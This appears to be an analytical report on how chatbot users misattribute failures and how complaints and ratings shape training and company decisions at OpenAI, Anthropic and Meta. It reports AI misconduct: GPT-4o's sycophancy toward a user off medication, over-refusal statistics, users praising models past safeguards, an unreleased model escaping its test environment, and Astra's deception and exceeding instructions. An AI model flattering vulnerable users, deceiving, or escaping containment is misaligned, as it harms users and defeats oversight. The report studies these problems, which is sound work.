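Dai and colleagues also built a monitor that checks new posts each day and raises an alert when a topic has grown significantly. On past data, a version tracking three topics would have flagged growing emotional reliance on ChatGPT on October 29, 2024, about six months before the sycophancy rollback. A company could start running the same monitor on complaints about refusals the day it tightens a filter. An alert would show only that complaints had grown, so the company would have to check its own logs to find out why.

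### What users could learn from changelogs

A complaint is easier to judge fairly if we know what the user could have found out when they wrote it. OpenAI published something about each of these three changes, but in each case left out information that a puzzled user would have needed:

| Change | What OpenAI published at the time | What it added later | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
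| GPT-5 launch, August 7, 2025 | ChatGPT was now a "single auto-switching system" | The switcher had broken for part of that day | The hours affected |
| Distress update, October 3, 2025 | Sensitive parts of conversations would go to GPT-5 Instant | Test results, on October 27 | Whether it affected a particular reply |
| GPT-5.2 Instant's personality, January 22, 2026 | A more conversational default style | An admission in March that the model could seem preachy | The new instructions |

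Users who found GPT-5 stupid on launch day had only the release note to go on, in which OpenAI promised a system combining "the best of our previous models". The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained that the automatic switcher had been out of action for "a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). Users who complained of poor answers could well have been describing a real fault a day before OpenAI explained it. Altman also promised to make it clearer which model was answering, but OpenAI did not label September's safety switches.

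The October update has a clear date, but OpenAI didn't publish the addendum with its test results until 24 days later. A user who got an unexpectedly concerned reply on October 10 could have read that sensitive messages now went to a different model, but not how much the responses had changed in OpenAI's tests.

The January entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* is more informative about which component changed. Its heading, "Personality System Prompt Update", shows that OpenAI changed the model's instructions and not its training. But OpenAI described the effect only as exchanges that feel "smoother and more natural". A user who began to find ChatGPT condescending that week could have learned when the system prompt changed, but could not have checked whether a new instruction was responsible.

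OpenAI can be much more specific. Dai and colleagues, citing OpenAI's release notes, report that the company rolled back o4-mini in June 2025 because of an increase in content flags. A user who had noticed odd behaviour from o4-mini that month could at least connect it with a dated change and a stated reason.

Retirements also tend to get exact dates. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI named the models it would remove from ChatGPT on February 13, including GPT-4o, and said nothing was changing in the API "at this time". But Wu reports that on February 17 OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the API version that tracked ChatGPT's GPT-4o. As of August 2026, the newest dated version of GPT-4o was from November 2024. Outsiders therefore can't test the GPT-4o that many people said they missed, which makes those people's claims about it much harder to verify.

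Even a careful reader has to check several sources to find out when a model changed. In October 2026, OpenAI announced account switching and larger usage allowances in its ChatGPT release notes, but described changes to models in a separate log, *Model Release Notes*. That log also covers the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how it intends its models to behave. An entry from August 18, 2026, ends with "a few other small changes and copy edits". A revision to the Model Spec doesn't show when, or whether, a model in use began to behave differently. To build their timeline, Dai and colleagues had to combine release notes, announcements, technical documentation and status reports.

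A company's own dates can also conflict. Rahimzadeh and colleagues, citing Anthropic's status page, date the Opus 4.1 bug to August 28–31, 2025. Anthropic's later postmortem describes a bug that affected Opus 4.1 for three days, starting on August 25. If these are the same fault, the difference hardly matters to a study that compares 55-day periods, but it does matter to someone checking whether a complaint from August 26 fits the bug.

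### How to measure misattribution

None of the three datasets records both the cause a user named and the verified cause of the failure, so the share of complaints that name the wrong cause remains unknown.

Wu comes closest to showing what users thought had gone wrong. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 7.91% were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms or other changes to the model's setup. But this theme combines several possible causes, and Wu didn't check whether any of them had affected the person posting. The reasons in the study are users' reasons for keeping GPT-4o, not their explanations of what went wrong. Wu's scheme also has no separate label for the belief that OpenAI was cutting costs.

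A study designed to measure misattribution could record these details for each complaint:

| Item | What the coder records |
|---|---|
| Failure | What the user saw, when, in which product and with which model selected |
| Named cause | The part of the system blamed and the motive suspected, as separate entries, or "none" |
| Certainty | Whether the user asserts the cause, suspects it or only asks |
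| Actual cause | What logs, company records or tests show |
| Strength of evidence | Confirmed for this conversation, documented for that product and date, or unknown |
| Public information | What the user could have read when they posted |
| Verdict | Correct, mixed, wrong or undetermined |

A complaint is "mixed" if the user is right about which part of the system caused the failure but wrong about the motive, or the reverse. Different people should code the cause the user named and the actual cause, without seeing each other's answers. Otherwise, a coder who knows about a filter update may read "they've ruined it" as a complaint about filters. At least two people should code each item so that the study can report how often they agree.

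Here is how the scheme would handle three invented posts:

| Post | Named cause | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7, 2025: "GPT-5 can't do fractions. They've given us a cheap model to save money." | A cheaper model, to cut costs | The switcher failed for part of that day | Undetermined |
| October 8, 2025: "I moaned about my boss and ChatGPT asked if I was safe. Great safety update." | A safety update | OpenAI had changed its handling of distress five days earlier | Probably correct |
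| July 3, 2026: "Fable 5 passed my login bug to Opus 4.8. Anthropic must be out of servers." | A shortage of computing capacity | The attached log gives cybersecurity as the reason | Wrong |

The subscriber in August may well have got a weaker model, because the switcher was broken for part of the day. If so, they were right about which part of the system was responsible, but wrong about the motive if the fault was accidental. A coder can't tell whether the subscriber got a weaker model without the time of the message and a record of which model answered. The subscriber couldn't have read about the fault until the following day.

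The October complaint matches a documented change to ChatGPT. The update probably caused the behavior, but ChatGPT might have asked the same question before it. A study could include such cases in one version of its results and exclude them from a stricter version that counts only causes confirmed for the individual conversation.

The developer's post is a clear misattribution, since the log shows which filter caused the switch. The guess was still reasonable, because Anthropic had been short of computing capacity the month before. If the developer had written only "Fable 5 is useless today", the post would count as a complaint but not a misattribution, because it would not name a cause.

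The rate would then be the number of complaints shown to name the wrong cause, divided by the number for which the evidence shows whether the named cause is right. Suppose researchers draw 1,000 complaints at random, 400 of them name a cause, and the evidence settles 100 of those. If 30 are wrong, the rate is 30% among the settled cases. For all 400, it could be from 7.5%, if the 300 unsettled complaints are all right, to 82.5%, if they are all wrong.

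The settled cases would also be unrepresentative, because most would come from faults that a company found and chose to explain. If a company disclosed its bugs but not its cost cutting, its suspicious users would look more mistaken than they were. Researchers could reduce this bias by asking people to donate their conversations along with a record of which model answered and whether a filter intervened. Chatbot apps could include that record in exported conversations.

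## How misplaced blame enters feedback and training data

A record of which model answered would also help the companies, because they use people's ratings to compare models and sometimes to train them. When someone clicks thumbs-down, the company learns that they were displeased, but not whether they objected to a refusal, a mistake, a sudden change of model or what they took to be cost cutting.

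### From a click to a reward

Suppose a user tells their chosen model about an argument with their sister. Safety routing passes the message to another model, which asks whether the user is safe at home. The user decides that the company switched models to save money, and clicks thumbs-down.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen to clicks like this. It describes how Meta trained the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For most kinds of feedback, Meta trained a small model, or predictor, to estimate whether a user would give it. Each training example contained the conversation so far (with the system's instructions), the answer, and a 1 or 0 for whether the user gave that feedback. With enough examples, a predictor can estimate how likely people are to give a thumbs-up to an answer that nobody has rated, and a company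 can use that estimate as a reward signal.

In this scheme, the record of the exchange would contain the user's message, the question about safety and a 1 for thumbs-down. It would leave out the user's theory about cost cutting and the name of the model that answered, so the predictor could link the thumbs-down only to the text. With enough similar records, the predictor would learn that people dislike it when a chatbot asks whether they are safe, even if many of them were objecting to the switch.

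The user would probably have clicked thumbs-down even if they had correctly blamed safety routing. A mistaken theory changes the data only if it changes how people rate, for example if someone who thinks the company has weakened their model starts judging ordinary answers more harshly. Otherwise, the misattribution happens later, when the company or its software interprets the click.

Meta found several reasons not to train directly on these predictions. People often gave their thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a useful clarifying question, so the predictors favoured long answers over questions. People also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common. The predictors relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier, so lingering annoyance about a switch two messages before could lower the score of a good answer.

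In the end, Meta used only its predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation. These predictions helped Meta choose which of several candidate answers to use as training examples, so users' reactions still influenced the model, but less directly. Meta also tried predicting thumbs-down but decided against using those predictions.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) turns a heart reaction into a yes-or-no reward. Other developers could use the alternatives it lists, such as thumbs ratings, the tone of the user's next message and whether the user comes back the next day.

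### When the wrong model gets the rating

Companies also use ratings to keep track of how well each model is doing. Suppose a company files every rating under the model the user selected, whichever model answered. In this invented example, people rate 1,000 answers, of which a safety model wrote 100:

| Who wrote the answer | Rated answers | Disliked | Dislike rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected model | 900 | 90 | 10% |
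| Safety model | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Both, filed under the selected model | 1,000 | 130 | 13% |

If the dislike rate was 10% before the company introduced the safety model, the selected model now seems to have got worse, although nobody has changed it. If the router later becomes more cautious and switches 200 of every 1,000 answers to the safety model, the selected model's apparent dislike rate rises to 16%. Engineers could spend weeks looking for a fault in the selected model, even though users like its answers as much as before.

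The company can correct this by storing each rating with the name of the model that wrote the answer. It can then calculate the two rates separately and see that the selected model's rate is still 10%.

No public evidence shows whether any company makes this mistake. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) explains how the company uses ratings, but it doesn't cover answers from a substitute model. It came out four months before ChatGPT's safety routing became public.

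Even when feedback is attributed to the right model, the gap between 40% and 10% doesn't show how much worse the safety model is, because the two models handle different conversations. People who have just argued with their sister may be harder to please whichever model replies.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, faced the same difficulty when measuring whether refusals drive people away. Kireyev used public logs of conversations with 15 models and identified the exact version of each model where the logs allowed it. Because model outputs are partly random, a model sometimes refuses one request and answers a nearly identical one, so Kireyev could compare what users did after a refusal with what they did after an answer.

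People using a model called Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal than after an answer. When Kireyev adjusted for what they had asked, the difference fell to 3 points, which could be due to chance. Most of the original gap came from the kinds of request that the model refused. A company could similarly compare emotional messages that its router switched with very similar ones that it didn't.

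### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In one well-documented case, ratings probably helped change a chatbot's behaviour by rewarding what people liked. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), when one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

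OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which cover things such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

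OpenAI's checks before release mostly came out well. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares the results with those of the old one, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were about tone and style, and nobody specifically flagged sycophancy. The release process had no test for sycophancy.

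OpenAI went ahead with the update because users had responded well, and later admitted this was "the wrong call". Its A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the same kind of feedback that had helped train the update also helped get it approved.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

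It is less clear how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the problem. Georgetown Law also quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. By late July, OpenAI had published no technical details that would let outsiders separate these causes.

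People did like the answers they rated favourably. OpenAI's mistake was to give those ratings too much weight, and misplaced blame doesn't seem to have played any part.

### How the weight on ratings can change the winner

A simple way to combine two reward signals is a weighted sum:

*R* = (1 − *w*) × *P* + *w* × *U*

*P* is the score from the primary signal, *U* is the score from users' ratings, and *w* is the weight on those ratings. OpenAI hasn't published its formula or its weights, so the numbers below are invented. In this example, a user has written that they feel fine and have stopped taking their tablets.

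| Answer | *P* | *U* | *R* when *w* = 0.2 | *R* when *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good for you! You know your body best." | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| "I'm glad you feel well, but please ring your doctor today." | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

When the weight *w* rises above about 0.56, training switches from favouring the answer that mentions the doctor to favouring the flattering one, even though neither answer has changed.

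Misplaced blame could make the reversal happen at a lower *w*. Suppose the advice to ring a doctor often comes from a safety model, and users rate it lower because they suspect cost cutting. If *U* for that answer falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the flattering answer wins whenever *w* is above about 0.45. Training at a company that uses a weight of 0.5 would then favour the flattering answer, even though the company hadn't changed the weights.

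### How people rate refusals

People usually vote against refusals when they have an alternative. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, examined 49,938 of the head-to-head votes on Chatbot Arena, in which people can also declare a tie. A language model trained on hand-labelled examples sorted the answers into types, including these four:

| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied |
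|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Refusal because of a technical limit | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers, while answers with caveats won 27%. The overall win rate for answers with caveats was higher, probably partly because the other model sometimes refused.

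Longer ethical refusals won more often, by about 9 percentage points for each standard deviation of extra length. Refusals that engaged more closely with the request also won slightly more often. But Pasch compared refusals that models had already written, so other differences between them could explain part of both results.

OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that models had refused on ethical grounds. These unflagged prompts included requests for light-hearted jokes and help with cheating in video games, but some of the refusals may still have been sensible because the tool doesn't cover every kind of harm. Refusals won 11% of votes when the tool had flagged the prompt and 7% when it hadn't. Since refusals usually lost even on flagged prompts, a vote against a refusal is poor evidence that the refusal was a mistake.

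Zheng and colleagues found something similar when they asked participants to imagine a motive. People preferred full answers to refusals even when the motive was harmful. The researchers also tested six AI systems that score answers, including five reward models of the kind used in training. The six systems often gave their lowest scores to partial answers, the kind of refusal that people disliked least. A chatbot trained on those scores could learn to refuse more bluntly than users wanted or safety required, and users' ratings wouldn't be the cause.

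AI judges may also rate refusals more favourably than human users do. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found a significant difference for ethical refusals but not for technical ones. Training a model on both AI judges' and users' ratings could therefore give it conflicting feedback on ethical refusals.

In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, participants were more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals, although they rated the invented answers as less accurate than true ones. A model trained to maximize that satisfaction could learn to guess instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The experiment didn't cover safety refusals, which people might rate differently.

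Users' behavior after a refusal can also mislead a company. Kireyev had enough data for precise estimates in 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect.

In one of those six, GPT-3.5 users may even have been more likely to continue after a refusal, though the estimate was very uncertain. Kireyev found that 78% of the non-empty messages they wrote next repeated or escalated the refused request. A reward for keeping the conversation going, like one of the two signals Meta used, could count these messages as a success.

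### How noisy user feedback is

Users also give feedback without clicking anything. Someone who asks for a chart and then writes "Could you label the y-axis?" is saying that the first attempt fell short. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looked for such remarks in two public collections of conversations. Human readers agreed fairly well on whether a message contained positive feedback, negative feedback or none. GPT-4o mini, which the study used to label more conversations, got only 55% of those labels right when it read whole conversations.

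Praise was a particularly risky signal. The prompts behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than average, and when the researchers read them, they found that users tended to praise models for going along with improper requests. In one of the collections, some users used praise to try to coax a model past its safeguards. A company that simply rewarded praised answers could therefore reward successful jailbreaks.

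Liu and colleagues then tried using the content of the complaints as well as the fact that people had complained. They had a stronger model use the complaints to rewrite the disappointing answers, then trained on the rewritten answers. This helped on a test of short questions, but not on one with longer, more complex questions.

Liu and colleagues also found that refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were no more common among answers that drew negative feedback. The rarity of refusals explains much of the apparent conflict with the Chatbot Arena votes. In Pasch's data, ethical refusals lost about half of their contests but were only 2.7% of all answers, so by the published percentages they account for about 4% of all losses. A general rise in thumbs-down ratings is therefore more likely to come from something other than refusals, unless a new filter has suddenly made refusals common,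 as Fable 5's did for biologists.

Careful ratings can be noisy too. Meta had three trained annotators judge which of two answers was more engaging. When its researchers tested a reward model against one randomly chosen annotator's judgments, training raised its accuracy from 59.0% to 60.2% at best. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to as much as 71.0%. Disagreement between annotators had made the improvement hard to see in the first test.

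Training too hard on a noisy reward can also backfire. A reward model trained on users' conversations rated answers from the twelfth version of Meta's model as better 70.7% of the time. But when Meta tested that version on real users, their measured depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to score well on the reward model rather than to satisfy people, and they set stricter limits for later versions.

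### Whether misplaced blame makes models less safe

OpenAI has acknowledged that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and both OpenAI and Meta have used such feedback in training. Misattributed complaints may therefore push models away from safe behaviour, but this is an inference. No company has reported training on ratings of switched or filtered answers and then finding its model less cautious.

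A company could test this by training two copies of a model, one with those ratings and one without, and comparing how they respond to people in distress and to harmful requests. The effect may be small, because ratings are only one of several signals and others reward safety directly.

There is also a good argument for taking the complaints seriously. As OpenAI put it, "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". Users are often the first to run into a false positive, and a company that relied only on its safety tests could block thousands of harmless requests without noticing.

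Meta's results show that a company can reduce false refusals by looking for them specifically. Over 15 versions, false refusals fell from over 20% to under 5% of answers to users, although they still made up around 20% of answers in the company's internal conversations. Meta asked annotators whether each answer was a false refusal and used an AI judge to track the rate. Both methods identified a particular fault, which users can't do with a thumbs-down.

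The company in the invented example could do the same with the 40 disliked answers from its safety model. Suppose reviewers find that 25 came from harmless conversations that the router shouldn't have switched, and 15 from people in real distress who disliked a question that the model was right to ask. The company could then fix the router and leave the safety model unchanged. If it trained the model on all 40 dislikes instead, the model might stop asking people in distress whether they are safe.

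## What complaints lead AI companies to change

Complaints also reach the people who decide what a company releases. These people can loosen a filter, explain a switch between models or bring back an old model without retraining anything. But they usually know much more about what annoyed users than about what a safety fix prevented.

### Why prevented harm gets less attention

Suppose a chatbot starts responding to desperate-sounding messages by asking whether the person is safe. In one week it asks 10,000 people. Of these, 9,900 were only having a bad day, and 300 of them complain. The other 100 were in real danger, and the question leads ten of them to call a friend or a helpline. In this invented example, the company would see 300 complaints and probably no thank-you notes. If it removed the question, the complaints would stop that week. The harm to people like those ten would come later,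 and the company might never hear about it.

The people most at risk from a sycophantic chatbot may not complain, because they may be enjoying themselves. For *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, New York Times reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They describe ChatGPT telling a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. Someone who believes that has no reason to complain. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate doesn't show how often ChatGPT contributed to those signs.

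Researchers can measure prevented harm, but only by testing for it. In their tests with simulated users, Kirgis and colleagues scored each harmful behaviour in a reply from 1 to 3 for strength and averaged the totals per turn. In ChatGPT's app, GPT-4o averaged 7.40 and GPT-5 averaged 2.26. The scores for reinforcing delusions fell from 3.57 to 1.06. Both models referred people to outside help about equally often, so most of the improvement came from what GPT-5 no longer wrote. Users may well notice that the chatbot has stopped praising them, but they can't see when it has avoided encouraging a delusion.

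A model's safety can also change a great deal while its name stays the same. In mid-August 2025, an AI grader found that the API version of ChatGPT's GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour on 14 test prompts. By early October, the same grader found more protective behaviour than harmful. Human graders, who scored only the October conversations, found about 2.6 times as much protective behaviour as harmful. If OpenAI can make a model this much safer without renaming it, it could also make one less safe, and complaints wouldn't reliably show which change had occurred.

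### How the blamed cause affects the response

The response that pays off for a company depends on what users think went wrong:

| What users blame | Response that would satisfy them | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict safety rules | Loosen the fix | People who needed it lose protection |
| A secret switch of model | Disclose the switch | People trying to evade the filter learn when it has caught them |
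| Their own prompt, or bad luck | None, so the company gains by hiding the fix better | Nobody reports its false positives |
| A worse new model | Restore the old one | The old model's faults come back |

OpenAI's concessions after GPT-5's launch closely matched users' complaints. Some paying users suspected they were getting cheaper models, so Altman promised about 3,000 uses of GPT-5's reasoning mode a week, according to Platformer, and a display showing which model was in use. He also brought back GPT-4o for people who missed it.

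The higher limits used more of OpenAI's computing power but didn't remove a safeguard. Users who wrongly blame cost cutting can therefore win a fairly harmless concession, while those who correctly blame a safety fix may ask the company to undo it.

Examples of companies hiding a fix better are hard to find because a well-hidden fix produces few complaints about safety. The public learned of Fable 5's limits on AI development work only because Anthropic described them in its system card.

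### GPT-4o's return and retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on Thursday, August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o for most users. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed course within 24 hours because paying customers asked it to, but Platformer reports that CEO Sam Altman promised to bring the model back that Sunday. Altman admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on for their work had been a mistake.

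OpenAI (2026) later confirmed that it had restored GPT-4o after "clear feedback from a subset of Plus and Pro users", two of its paid plans. These users wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI said this feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, along with new settings for tone. Few decisions in this area have such a well-documented link to complaints.

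Restoring GPT-4o probably left the people who went back to it less protected. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, it scored about three times as high as GPT-5 for harmful behaviour. The simulated users in those tests were unusually open to strange ideas, so the difference might be much smaller for someone writing a novel. From late September, safety routing partly offset the lost protection by replacing GPT-4o in some of the conversations where it was riskiest.

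When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT in January 2026, it justified the decision by saying that newer models now had the improvements people had asked for and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The usage figure is weaker support than it seems, because it may include free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty had that choice, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. ChatGPT also had hundreds of millions of daily users, so even 0.1% could be a few hundred thousand people.

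This time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision to retire GPT-4o, although the #keep4o campaign continued into March. OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice, whereas Platformer had argued after the August backlash that people deserve at least several months to move to another model. But GPT-4o's users had known since August that OpenAI wanted to replace it. The announcement didn't give safety as a reason, so the retirement isn't evidence that OpenAI put safety ahead of complaints.

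GPT-5.1, which user feedback had shaped, didn't last long either. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives March 11, 2026, as the date it left ChatGPT, about four months after its release.

### Altman's October 2025 statement

On October 14, 2025, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He acknowledged that this had made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems", as Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) reports. He wrote that OpenAI had since "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools, so it could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. He promised users more control over ChatGPT's personality within weeks and, around December, access to erotica for adults who had verified their age.

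Altman admitted that safety fixes had caused a visible failure, but he didn't say which fixes. Gizmodo took him to mean age controls. He could also have meant GPT-5's training, the safety routing, or the distress update, which was only 11 days old, so we can't tell which complaints he was confirming. Gizmodo adds that users had called ChatGPT "lobotomized" around the time of the restrictions, but the timing alone doesn't show that the restrictions caused those complaints.

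Complaints probably influenced OpenAI's decision to relax ChatGPT's rules. *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will become friendly again* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) reports that the change followed feedback that ChatGPT had lost some of its charm. Sherwood News quotes Altman promising a chatbot that "behaves more like what people liked about 4o". But he justified the change by pointing to the new tools, and its safety depends on how well they work. The test results that OpenAI published on October 27 covered the distress update, so they can't show how a more relaxed version would behave.

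Altman later said the new freedoms would not "apply across the board". According to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*, he said that minors needed significant protection and that OpenAI would treat people in a mental health crisis very differently from everyone else. This would be a more precise fix than loosening the rules for everyone, provided OpenAI can tell who is in crisis. That is difficult because so few users are. OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% would mean that 700 in a million users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would miss 70 people and flag nearly 10,000 by mistake.

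Senator Josh Hawley, who was circulating a draft bill to ban AI companions for minors, also criticized the statement, but from the other side. He asked how a supposedly restrictive chatbot had come to encourage children to harm themselves.

At the end of January 2026, the adult version was still unfinished, although OpenAI had introduced age prediction in most markets. OpenAI reduced refusals sooner. In its January post, it listed unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses" among the areas that users had said needed work. In March it released GPT-5.3 Instant, which refused less, again citing user complaints. The examples published with the release, such as the archery question, show better answers to harmless requests, but not whether answers to harmful requests also improved.

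### Engagement and retention

In his October post, Altman wrote that ChatGPT should act like a friend only if the user wanted it to, "not because we are usage-maxxing". But the Times investigation shows that usage had mattered in at least one important decision that year.

By April 2025, OpenAI was closely watching how many people returned to ChatGPT each day or week. For that month's GPT-4o update, which proved sycophantic, engineers compared several candidate versions in A/B tests. Four employees told the Times that users were more likely to return daily to the winner, known internally as HH. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH prolonged conversations and praised people too readily, but OpenAI released it anyway.

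In this case, complaints made ChatGPT safer but left a sycophantic version as the default. The return rate had been higher with HH, but vocal users hated the flattery, and OpenAI decided to withdraw the update within two days. The company went back to a March version called GG. Altman's criticism of "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic also applied to GG, but going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding.

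A month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives another reason to be wary of return rates. Among its 981 participants, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, since lonely people may use chatbots more. But a count of daily users doesn't distinguish heavy use from light use. Someone who asks for a recipe each morning and someone who spends all day on a formula they think will change the world each count as one daily user.

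In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" inside OpenAI. He told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Altman promised to relax the restrictions that same month. The Times doesn't say which came first, and there is no public evidence that one led to the other.

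OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company builds ChatGPT to help users "thrive and reach their goals". She said it also looks at whether people return, because that shows ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are some evidence of usefulness, since people do abandon products that don't help them. But people also return to things they have become dependent on, and a return rate alone doesn't distinguish the two. OpenAI didn't always put engagement first, as it also released GPT-5 that year, which was much less flattering.

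Competition could prompt the same changes as complaints. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT as Google caught up. Fox Business' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman issues ‘code red’ to bolster ChatGPT’s quality*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that his memo called for ChatGPT to answer a wider range of questions. This could mean fewer refusals or better answers on unfamiliar subjects.

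### Lawsuits, governments and internal standards

Lawsuits make individual harms visible. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful death suits. One came from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. After they sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations and said it was working on better support for people in crisis. The suit probably added urgency to work that was already under way. In June, OpenAI's head of safety systems had told colleagues about his team's work on protecting vulnerable users, and GPT-5 came out before the Raines sued.

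Governments can stop a release. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, and the model returned with a stricter cybersecurity filter. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes a letter in which the US commerce secretary reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and report malicious activity. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The company said it didn't believe this kind of process should become "the long-term default".

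The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, once Anthropic had a stricter filter, which the company expected to block harmless coding work more often. Biologists, who had complained since launch, waited about two months for a more precise filter. This was partly because a precise filter takes longer to build than a strict one. But Anthropic also had a much stronger reason to hurry in June, when it couldn't offer the model to anyone.

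A company's own standards can also slow it down. In July 2026, an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, showed that isolated test environments alone couldn't contain OpenAI's most capable models. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a second concern, early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

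On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, and the rating required stronger safeguards.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on September 28 it confirmed that it wouldn't, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

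Public complaints about GPT-6.1 Astra can't have driven this decision, because OpenAI had never released the model. Commercial motives may have played a part, since customers don't want software that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI was willing to accept a delay, which is different from keeping an unpopular safety fix in a product people already use.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described several layers of protection, from isolated test environments during research to monitoring after release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools. If such safeguards delay a release, users who don't know why could easily blame technical problems.

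### Whether misattribution weakens safety

When users blame the wrong cause for a failure, a company could respond by reducing protection and so weaken safety. There is no well-documented case of this happening.

| Case | Result | Link to complaints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | OpenAI withdrew the update | Strong, since OpenAI acted within days of an outcry |
| GPT-4o's removal, August 2025 | OpenAI restored the old model | Confirmed by OpenAI |
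| Refusals and preachy replies, early 2026 | A real loosening | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| Fable 5's hidden limits, June 2026 | More disclosure | Strong, since Anthropic apologised the day after launch |
| Fable 5's biology filter, August 2026 | A more precise filter | Uncertain, since Anthropic knew before launch that it needed one |
| Claude Opus 5's biology questions, 2026 | No fallback | Timing only |
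| Campaign to keep GPT-4o, 2026 | No change to the retirement | None |

A change that follows complaints may have another cause. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* presents Opus 5 as an answer to many of the complaints about Fable 5, partly because biology questions to Opus 5 aren't redirected to a weaker model. But Anthropic said it made this change because Opus 5 is less dangerous in biology. When the company later released the more capable Opus 5.5, it added biology filters similar to Fable 5's, even though users had objected to those filters. That fits Anthropic's explanation better than the idea that it had given in to complaints.

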